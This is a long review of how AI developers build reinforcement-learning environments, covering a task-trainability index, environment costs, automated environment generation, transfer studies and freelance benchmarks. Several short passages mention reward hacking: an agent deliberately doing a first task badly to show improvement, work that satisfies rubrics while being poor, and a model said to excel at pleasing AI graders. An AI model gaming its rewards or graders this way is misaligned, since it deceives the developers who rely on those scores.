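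Changing the model's weights could preserve such skills. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study material, and train on it. The reward depended on how well the updated model answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone. But as the model trained on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

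Forgetting is the main technical obstacle to this kind of learning. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. Ordinary training lowered its score on those questions by 89%. Training only the few parts of a special memory layer that the new facts used most lowered it by 11%. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave a model a demonstration, then used the model to train a copy of itself that could not see the demonstration. The copy learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. These are laboratory results on small sets of facts and skills, and an employee's first year involves far more of both.

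Cursor already updates Composer every few hours from customers' responses, so in one sense the model keeps learning after its release. However, it learns what works for customers on average, and one customer's correction has almost no effect. A model that learned separately at each company would be more useful, but its developer would have to test thousands of different models for new faults, whereas Cursor has to test only one after each update.

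Training an agent to learn a job over weeks would also bring back the credit assignment problem. The environment would have to simulate something like an employee's first month, with conventions to discover and colleagues who correct mistakes. A group of eight attempts would require simulating eight such months, and a good question asked in the first week might not improve the agent's work until the fourth. If developers tried to shorten this by rewarding improvement between the first task and the last, an agent could get more reward by doing the first task badly.

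## How much of the economy's work can be covered, and at what cost

Until agents can learn new jobs as quickly as people do, developers have to provide practice at each kind of work, or hope that practice at some kinds makes agents better at the others. How much of the economy they can cover depends on how many tasks suit reinforcement learning and how much it costs to build a training environment for each one.

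### An index of 17,951 tasks

O*NET, a US government database, divides occupations into tasks. One of an accountant's tasks, for example, is to prepare adjusting journal entries, which correct a company's books at the end of an accounting period. In May 2026, Philip Moreira Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London published an index of how feasible it is to build a training environment for each of 17,951 of these tasks, in 894 occupations. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), they wanted to know which jobs AI systems could learn, not just what current software can do.

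A language model scored the tasks. It first classified 40.7% of them as requiring substantial physical work, which set their index to 0. It then scored each of the other 10,640 tasks on eight dimensions, using whole numbers from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suitable for reinforcement learning. The last column below shows example scores for the journal entries, assigned by hand.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average | Journal entries |
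|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 4.5 | 8 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and cheap to copy | 5.4 | 8 |
| Observability | The relevant information is in digital records | 5.5 | 6 |
| Variability | One case is much like another | 3.7 | 5 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 4.4 | 5 |
| Feedback | Signals of success are frequent and specific | 4.6 | 7 |
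| Tool access | The agent can work through code or text | 6.1 | 7 |
| Output | The task leaves a product that someone can inspect | 6.4 | 9 |

The index rescales the mean so that it runs from 0 to 100:

index = (mean score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

The journal entries have a mean score of 6.875 and an index of 65, compared with an average index of 45.5 for all non-physical tasks. They score well on verification because an expert can prepare the correct entries in advance. They score lower on observability because an accountant may have to ask a colleague what a payment was for.

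An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Fully digital clerical jobs, such as data entry and payroll, score highest, while stonemasonry and floor laying score near zero. No occupation scores above 71, and the average is 27, partly because most jobs include some physical tasks. Scores are highest for mid-career workers on upper-middle wages.

In 2018, *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* rated 18,156 O*NET tasks for their suitability for machine learning and found that it could fully automate few occupations. A widely cited 2024 measure by Eloundou and colleagues gives a task its top score if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes. That measure correlates at 0.88 with the new index, but at only 0.15 when physical tasks are left out, so the high overall correlation comes mostly from both measures separating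 physical jobs from the rest.

Power plant operators and railway conductors, for example, score low on the 2024 measure because they write little, but high on the new index because they choose from a limited set of actions and instruments quickly show the result. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists show the opposite pattern. A language model can draft a chief executive's letters, but it is hard to build an environment that rewards good decisions about the company's future. Good decision-making was one of Hubinger's four test cases, and on this index it is among the hardest to train.

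Tomei and Klein Teeselink also looked for an effect on hiring, using monthly job openings in 867 occupations. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, openings fell by 2.9% for each standard deviation of the index, relative to similar occupations. The p-value was 0.085, above the usual 0.05 threshold. ChatGPT's release is a poor starting date for this test, because the current wave of reinforcement learning began with o1 in 2024.

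### How far to trust the index

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model, scored each task from its one-line description and the name of the occupation. Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked the scoring guide against known cases of deployment but left a comparison with human experts to future work. The guide also counts methods that could plausibly exist within five years, so a high score may depend on AI judges that nobody has built yet.

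Averaging can hide a weakness that makes a task impractical to train. For example, a trader's task of placing orders so large that the market reacts to them might score 8 on seven dimensions but only 1 on simulability, the score given to settings that need live markets or real people with something at stake. Its index would be 68, higher than for the journal entries, even though according to the scoring guide training is impractical without a simulable environment.

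Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by arguing that a task nobody can simulate is no better for training than one nobody can check. This is a good reason to weight the two dimensions equally, but it also suggests using the lowest score instead of the average. Tasks that score very low on one dimension but high on others are probably uncommon, since the eight scores tend to rise and fall together and a single factor accounts for 65% of their variation. However, the model gave all eight scores in one response, so its overall assessment of a task may have influenced every score.

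The test for physical work, by contrast, underestimates what reinforcement learning can cover. It scores folding laundry and assembling boxes as zero, although robots have already learned both tasks partly through reinforcement learning.

A high score also doesn't measure how reliable the trained agent would be. A payroll agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts might be good enough, because someone can correct the payment. An agent that ran a power plant would have to be far more reliable, and its developers would need to simulate rare emergencies accurately.

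### What developers have built so far

Feasible environments are useful only if somebody builds them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched examples from 43 public benchmarks for AI agents to O*NET's jobs and skills. Most of the examples involve programming or mathematics, an area with 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of office work hardly appear:

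| Kind of work | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to researchers preferring convenient tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Managers and lawyers often have ambiguous aims, and the consequences of their decisions can take a long time to appear.

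Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of O*NET's areas of work, or 13 of its 23 broad job families. The figures for the individual benchmarks are also multiples of one twenty-third, so a single example was apparently enough for a whole family to count as covered, which makes the 56.5% generous. The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to its coverage. GDPval's 220 professional tasks cover 11 families, while the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, cover only six.

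These are public tests, and AI companies keep most of their training environments private. The companies' priorities seem to be broadening. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected rapid growth in office workflows, and one thought mathematics was shrinking as a share of the work.

Finance is one of the newer areas. Halluminate, a San Francisco start-up with nine employees, builds simulated environments for financial work and sells to four of the five large American laboratories with closed models, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In August 2026 Halluminate published a test of 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals. In one task, the agent had to amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the test.

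The industry as a whole may also cover more work than any one model does. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments at the data company Scale AI, said that laboratories were diverging, with some concentrating on programming and others on businesses or consumers. A customer could then use one company's model for accounts and another's for booking concerts. Together, these models would still fill the economic niches Hubinger had in mind, though no single model would fill them all.

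### What environments and tasks cost

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published the most detailed public figures on prices. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000. The software is a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

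Developers can spread the cost of the software over many tasks. If a $20,000 website supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy of Slack that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each, but its owner can also combine it with other products. Kourabi and Patel describe joining Slack to a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change when the agent is midway through a task.

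A laboratory that wants exclusive use of an environment or task pays four to five times as much. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Quality control is the main difficulty in producing more environments and tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors who use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write themselves.

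More recent figures are about revenue rather than prices. Scale AI told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. By October, Halluminate's annualised revenue had passed $50 million. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Inc. Russia that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. He sells environments, so he benefits if customers believe this, but models do learn little from tasks they almost always solve.

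### Few costly tasks or many cheap ones

How much a developer should pay for a task depends partly on how much computing power the model will use to practise it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this for difficult programming tasks. They assumed that an attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens, and priced these at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4's output:

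500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 per task

Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per task, based on an assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

Both estimates allow for a similar number of attempts (Erdil and colleagues' figures imply 320), so they differ in the cost of each attempt. Greenblatt expects companies to train on many shorter tasks as well as the hardest ones. He also thinks companies might charge customers about three times what the computing costs them. Dividing $2,400 by three gives $800, which is within his range. Erdil and colleagues argue for the full price because a company could otherwise sell the same computing power to customers, but this holds only if customers would buy all of it.

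The difference in practice costs matters for their main argument, which is that computing power and good tasks are complements, so a company that economises on one wastes the other. Suppose a developer chooses between a $100 task and a $2,000 task. If practice on either task costs $2,400, the totals are $2,500 and $4,400, and the expensive task is the better buy if the model learns at least 1.8 times as much from it. If practice costs only $100, the totals are $200 and $2,100, and the model has to learn at least 10.5 times as much from the expensive task.

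Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and would rely on full-time experts instead of cheap contractors or automatic generation. They run Mechanize, which builds such tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Five months later, the usual price in Barber and Denain's survey was still at or below $2,000. Greenblatt thought the prediction might be at least ten times too high for the average environment. He thought companies could easily buy more computing power but couldn't quickly increase their spending on good environments.

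### The cost of covering every non-physical task

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company wanted training for all the non-physical tasks in the index, about 10,600, with 100 variants of each at $1,000 per variant:

10,600 × 100 × $1,000 = $1.06 billion

Copying 1,000 software products at $300,000 each would add $300 million to the cost. Practice would add between about $11 million and $1.1 billion using Greenblatt's figures, or $2.5 billion using Erdil and colleagues' figures.

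A leading AI company could afford this. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the calculation | Cost of the tasks |
|---|---|
| None | $1.1 billion |
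| $200 per variant | $0.2 billion |
| $2,000 per variant | $2.1 billion |
| 10 variants of each task | $0.1 billion |
| 1,000 variants of each task | $10.6 billion |
| Exclusive use, at 4.5 times the price | $4.8 billion |

The number of variants is the least certain of these. An O*NET task can be as broad as "prepare reports", which means something different in a hospital than in a shipyard. Ten variants might be plenty if models apply what they learn to similar cases, and 1,000 might be too few if they don't.

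The calculation also assumes that money can buy a working grader for every task. At least a quarter of the non-physical tasks, more than 2,600, score 3 or less on verification. For many of these, paying more would buy a more detailed rubric but would not settle what counts as good work. The same share scores 3 or less on simulability. If developers can cover only the easier tasks, both the cost and the share of work covered fall.

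Finding enough workers may be harder than finding the money. At $100 an hour, $1,000 pays for ten hours of work, so the whole set would take 10.6 million hours, or about 5,300 people working full-time for a year. These people would have to come from hundreds of occupations, and someone would have to check their work. Demand for their work would also continue after the first year. If Wu is right about complexity, and prices rise in proportion, replacing the whole set two years later would cost 8 to 16 times as much. Both problems would be much smaller if models could build the environments.

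### Models that build environments

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an automatic method for building environments in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An AI agent receives a category of task, such as planning a holiday. It searches the internet for relevant data, stores the data in a database, and writes tools to search it, such as one that lists every hotel in a city. It then invents a simple task, along with a program that solves it using only those tools and another program that checks the answer. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. The agent then makes the task harder, adding tools where necessary, and repeats the process.

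One of the resulting tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must together cost at most 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a trip that meets all the rules takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a proposed trip meets them.

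DeepSeek discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the tasks that DeepSeek's report lists for training agents. Most of the other tasks in that list involved web search or programming with real tools. On a sample of 50 generated tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best closed model 62%, so the tasks were hard enough to learn from. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved the model's scores on outside tests of tool use.

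The same agent writes the task, the solution and the check, so a misunderstanding that affects all three will go unnoticed. The method also works only for tasks with rules that a program can check. A trip plan could satisfy every rule and still be unpleasant to follow because it puts an hour's journey between lunch and the museum. Building environments automatically therefore makes it cheaper to cover work that was already easy to grade, but does much less for management and law.

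Other projects have produced more environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks that models built from a list of 100 scenario names. More than 85% of the generation steps worked at the first attempt, and most failures needed only small repairs. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 6,800 environments in 100 fields, with 79,925 tasks that software can verify. They used a language model to simulate the software in these environments, despite the risk of inconsistent responses. Training on attempts at these tasks improved results on several tests, including some with real programming interfaces. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) tried to address the narrow coverage that Wang and colleagues found by using the US government's classification of occupations to choose what to generate.

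*Envs-FORGE* (2026) measured the gain from generated environments more directly. Training on 100 of them raised a model's score from 40.0% to 49.2% on one test of command-line work, from 23.0% to 29.4% on another, and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Simpler methods of generating 100 environments produced about two-thirds to three-quarters of each gain. Generation used 2.9 million tokens, which would cost $43 at Grok 4's price.

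The lowest published cost is about $1.08 per task, from *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which describes 105 generated command-line tasks. At that price, the 1.06 million variants in the earlier calculation would cost about $1.1 million. But the figure excludes the cost of testing the tasks, and it applies to work done entirely in text on a computer.

The same paper gives a reason to distrust large task counts. It measured each task's depth, meaning the number of turns, or rounds of commands, that the task really requires. Of 35 earlier tasks, 26 had a depth of 1, while new tasks built in the same environments all had a depth of at least 20. A developer who bought the earlier tasks to train an agent for long jobs would have got very little of that training, however many tasks there were. The shallow website copies in Echoverse raised a similar concern.

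Adding environments still helps when they differ from one another. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, finds that gains grow with the logarithm of the number of environments but soon level off without diversity. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling adds the same amount, so if going from 100 environments to 200 adds two points, going from 200 to 400 adds two more.

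This partly supports Erdil and colleagues, because it shows that many similar tasks are a poor investment. But they also expected quality to come from human labour, and automatic methods now provide some of that quality for a few dollars or less. The evidence so far comes mainly from programming and tool use. Human experts will probably remain necessary for longer in fields such as private equity, where the data are confidential and only people who have worked on deals can recognise a bad contract.

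### Whether better environments will speed up progress

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that replacing companies' early, often shoddy environments with good ones was necessary to continue the existing trend in AI progress, and would not cause the sudden jump in ability that some people expected. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look large to the people working on them, and progress would slow without them. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.

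He also considered that progress could speed up if companies had barely begun to benefit from good environments and if environments were a much better investment than their other projects. He saw little public evidence for this. Money spent on environments comes out of other work that was probably almost as useful.

Greenblatt did expect environments to improve a great deal. He suggested that a company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on them, which might exceed $1 billion for the largest companies. A billion dollars would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. A million is almost exactly the number of variants in the calculation above. So his argument is compatible with wide coverage, as long as it arrives gradually.

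Automatic building is the most likely exception, because better models could build better environments, which would train better models. Greenblatt accepted that this could accelerate progress, but saw no reason to expect a sudden threshold, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of good environments, so a model would need to complete at least 80% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected models to reach that level in about three years.

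The results since then fit the gradual version. Models now produce thousands of usable environments, but researchers still design the process, and most of the tasks are ones a program can check. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate when cheating counts as failure, is still below the level Greenblatt specified.

The trend he describes is also narrower than Hubinger's question. It measures software tasks that are self-contained and easy to verify, and Greenblatt expects ability on these to improve faster than usefulness in real work. Progress could therefore stay on trend for years while management and legal work remained poorly covered.

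## Whether skills carry over to untrained tasks and to paid work

A company that spent a billion dollars on environments would still train its model on only a sample of the work people do. Whether the sample is large enough depends on how well the model's skills transfer to tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay on environments as a bottleneck distinguishes two properties of a training environment. One is how much better a generally intelligent agent would score in it than a narrow one. The other is whether training can reach such an agent through small changes that each raise the score. In a business simulation, for example, a generally intelligent agent might be the best possible manager. But if memorising the simulator's price patterns raises profits faster at every stage, training will produce an agent that does that instead.

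The easy paths hypothesis holds that many environments have both properties, while the hard paths hypothesis holds that few do, even among large collections of separate tasks. Features that might help include competition between many agents, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback.

Ngo's main argument for hard paths comes from the history of AI. People used to think that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best humans at chess. Chess turned out not to require it, and neither did Go or StarCraft. The programs that won these games were useless outside them. Neural networks learn what they get feedback on, and a score on a fixed set of tasks gives no feedback on anything else. Ngo thought that anyone who claims to have identified tasks that will produce general intelligence should explain why earlier researchers were wrong about theirs.

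Human evolution shows that an environment can produce general intelligence without being designed, but it tells us little about how hard it is to build such an environment. Nobody designed our ancestors' environment, and it still produced mathematicians, but Ngo argued that we would observe this however rare such environments are. If only one living planet in a million had one, everyone able to ask the question would live on one of those planets.

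Many features of our ancestors' lives may have contributed to human intelligence, including large groups, cooperative hunting, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. Ngo imagined giving other animals as many neurons as we have, without adding weight or energy use, and letting their brains evolve while their bodies stayed the same. He expected most species to get better at what they already do, and few to be doing advanced mathematics after a hundred million years.

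One commenter objected that environments weren't holding the field back, since nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator and agents still hadn't mastered the Atari games they already had. Ngo accepted that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power.

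Others pointed to GPT-3, which had acquired a wide range of abilities just by predicting text. An AI that learns from human writing also avoids a problem evolution faced, that understanding language has no benefit until somebody else is using it. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments mattered less than he had thought. But he doubted that it could reason, and compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which had also succeeded at a task that turned out not to need reasoning. One critic blamed GPT-3's architecture and expected a better one to learn reasoning from the same text.

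Later developments partly support each of them. Developers produced reasoning models by keeping GPT-3's basic architecture, the transformer, and adding practice on problems with checkable answers. This suggests that Ngo was right to emphasise the training task. However, Yue and colleagues found that models could already occasionally solve most of these problems before the extra practice, so text had taught them more reasoning than he expected. AI companies now have far more computing power and spend heavily on environments, which is consistent with his view of the future bottleneck.

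AlphaGo could play only Go, but some recent results suggest that skills can carry over easily to untrained tasks. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. It described each game's mechanics as logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

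Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks it never explicitly trained the model on.

Neither result is a controlled test of transfer, because the companies don't publish what they train on. A game can be new to a model even if the model has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Fable 5.2 may likewise have practised other tasks that involve judging positions from images.

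GPT-6.2 Astra also shows signs of the narrowness that Ngo predicted. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has difficulty working out what a user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, although he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, training improved the model's performance on what the graders measured more than it improved its judgement.

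### Thousands of environments and replication training

If narrow training causes narrow skills, developers could try training on far more kinds of task. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who also argued for Mechanize that cheap tasks waste computing power, predict in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that this will work. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a language model and then adapted it to each task separately. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, often better than the specially adapted models. The three expect models trained in thousands of varied environments to adapt to new tasks in the same way.

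They estimate how much practice this would take from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each problem, the whole set represents:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours, or about 6 years of non-stop work

R1's reinforcement learning used about a thousandth of the computing power that leading companies use for pretraining. Matching that amount, with the same number of attempts at each problem, would therefore take about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues think 10,000 years is the right order of magnitude, and compare it to the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

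This is much more than covering the economy once. The earlier cost calculation for covering every non-physical task in O*NET involved 1.06 million task variants. If each took a person eight hours, they would add up to just under 1,000 years of non-stop work.

Barnett and colleagues propose getting enough tasks through replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing piece of software and has to reproduce it. A grader then compares the model's program with the original. If the original is a command-line tool that encrypts files, for example, the grader encrypts the same thousand files with both programs and gives a reward only if every output matches. The original program supplies the correct output for any file, so nobody has to write an answer key.

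A tool of this kind might have 10,000 lines of code. To reproduce it, the model would have to read instructions closely, work without errors for a long time, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep going when something almost works. Current models are often weak at these skills, which are useful in most jobs. Such software is also abundant, as text was for GPT-3.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests still takes substantial engineering. Tests on a thousand ordinary files, for example, could miss that the copied program fails on an empty one. They also accept that programmers seldom have to reproduce existing software exactly, and they doubt that this training would be enough to automate all work, since an excellent programmer may still be a poor manager.

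The best reply to their prediction is that environments lack the variety of the text used to train GPT-3. People write about almost everything they do, so a large enough collection of text covers most human activities. An environment exists only where somebody has built a grader, and ten thousand software projects may include no negotiations, patients or undecided clients. Replication training also gives the model a specification of what to build, so the model doesn't practise working out what someone wants, which is the skill that thezvi found lacking in Astra.

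Barnett and colleagues could respond that software contains knowledge of many professions. A model has to get the rules of accounting right to reproduce an accounting package, and has to handle shifts and emergencies to reproduce a hospital's scheduling system. But it would learn those rules from the specification, much as it could from a textbook, without learning how an accountant decides which rule applies to an unusual payment.

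### Why companies pay to teach office skills

Patel objects to training models in Excel and web browsing, and he draws the opposite conclusion about the same industry. People don't rehearse every program they might one day use at work, so he takes the spending on this training as a sign that models can't yet learn such skills on the job.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and next week the biologist will have some other small task. Building a training set for every such task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new colleague could learn each one from a short explanation.

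However, an AI company might buy practice in office software even if its models learned quite well on the job. Employers have to teach a skill to each person separately, but an AI company can teach it once and put it into every copy of a model. If a $300,000 replica of Slack improves a model with ten million users, it costs three cents per user. For a similar reason, employers prefer applicants who already know Excel, even though others could learn it. The spending therefore shows that teaching common skills in advance is profitable, but not how well the models learn.

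This reply works only for skills that many customers share. No AI company will build an environment for one laboratory's slides, and a lot of ordinary work depends on such local knowledge. To do that work, a model has to learn from what it sees in the workplace, and the methods for making such learning last are still experimental.

### Experiments on transfer

Barnett and colleagues' prediction depends on training in some environments improving a model's performance in others. Researchers have tested this directly, but with much smaller models and far fewer environments than the prediction requires.

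The easiest kind of transfer is to a familiar task with one rule changed. In early 2025, Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They trained it with one rule for the value of jacks, queens and kings, and tested it with another. They did the same with a navigation task, switching between compass directions and instructions such as "left".

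| Test with the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new rule, while imitating correct answers made the model worse than before. This matters because many agent projects rely heavily on imitation. But the card-game gain was small, and in both tests the new task was almost the same as the training task.

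Late in 2025, Zhiyuan Zeng, Hamish Ivison and colleagues published a set of 400 environments, each of which generates problems, checks the answers, and adjusts the difficulty as the model improves. Training on larger subsets of these consistently led to better results on environments that the model hadn't seen.

They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's ProRL project, which had already had unusually long training, on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside tests of reasoning rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points with more than three times the computing power, so adding variety was clearly the better use of computing power. The gain from 400 environments was still modest, and it came on tests whose answers are as easy to check as those of the training problems.

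Skills transfer less well to fields the model knew little about beforehand. Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reading tables, and used them to train open Qwen models. Training in other fields easily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science. In logic, simulation and reading tables, the models made meaningful gains only when they trained on the same kind of problem. The researchers attribute this difference to pretraining, because internet text contains much more mathematics, programming and science. Transfer may therefore be least reliable for the specialised work that models know least about, so that work most needs its own environments.

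These experiments used short problems. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, by the data company Surge AI, tested longer office tasks in a single detailed environment, a simulated customer-support department. One pass through the training tasks raised the success rate of GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks in the same department. It also raised scores on three outside tests of tool use by 4.5, 7.4 and 6.8 points. One of those tests covers customer service for a shop, which is similar to the training tasks. Surge AI also sells environments, so it has a financial interest in the results.

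In that study, the gains outside the simulated department were roughly half the gain inside it. In Echoverse, where a model mostly imitated successful attempts, the gains on live websites were a tenth to a sixth of the gain on the project's own tests. These fractions are imprecise because the tests differ so much, but the experiments suggest that training in environments helps with similar work, and helps less as the work becomes less familiar. No published experiment has trained a leading model in thousands of environments and then tested it in professions those environments didn't cover.

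### Real freelance projects

Another approach is to give finished models real jobs and see how many they can do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music, data analysis and games. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

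Three reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. Nearly acceptable work counts as a failure.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that an AI could satisfy the rubric with work no professional would hand in, particularly in design. Training on such rubrics would presumably encourage that kind of work.

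When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The paper classifies 45.6% of the early agents' failures as poor-quality work, sometimes like a child's drawing, and 35.7% as incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Other failures included corrupt files and a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The successes were mainly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and finding data.

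By July 2026 the rate had risen considerably, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous best) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's rate corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. It failed a project to redesign an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Its ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

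The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. After calibration on older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the judge's acceptances must have been wrong. To catch the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and examine the shapes, and today's agents are weak at this kind of computer use. A developer who trained a model against this judge would often reward work that clients reject, so these projects are hard to turn into training tasks even though freelancers do them every day.

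The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. It could help a developer choose between two versions of a model, as long as neither version had been trained on the judge's scores.

The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. An AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it fails at transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons work for software because longer software tasks are generally harder for models, but we can't use them to predict when models will be able to do a week of an architect's work.

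### Professional tasks and computer use

Results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, are much more favourable. The test covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, the model has to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a spreadsheet of prices and looking up international standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

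Expert reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score in February 2026, at 74%, winning 60% of the comparisons and tying 14%. A few tasks have become easier with time. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still in the future, and a model can now look up what happened.

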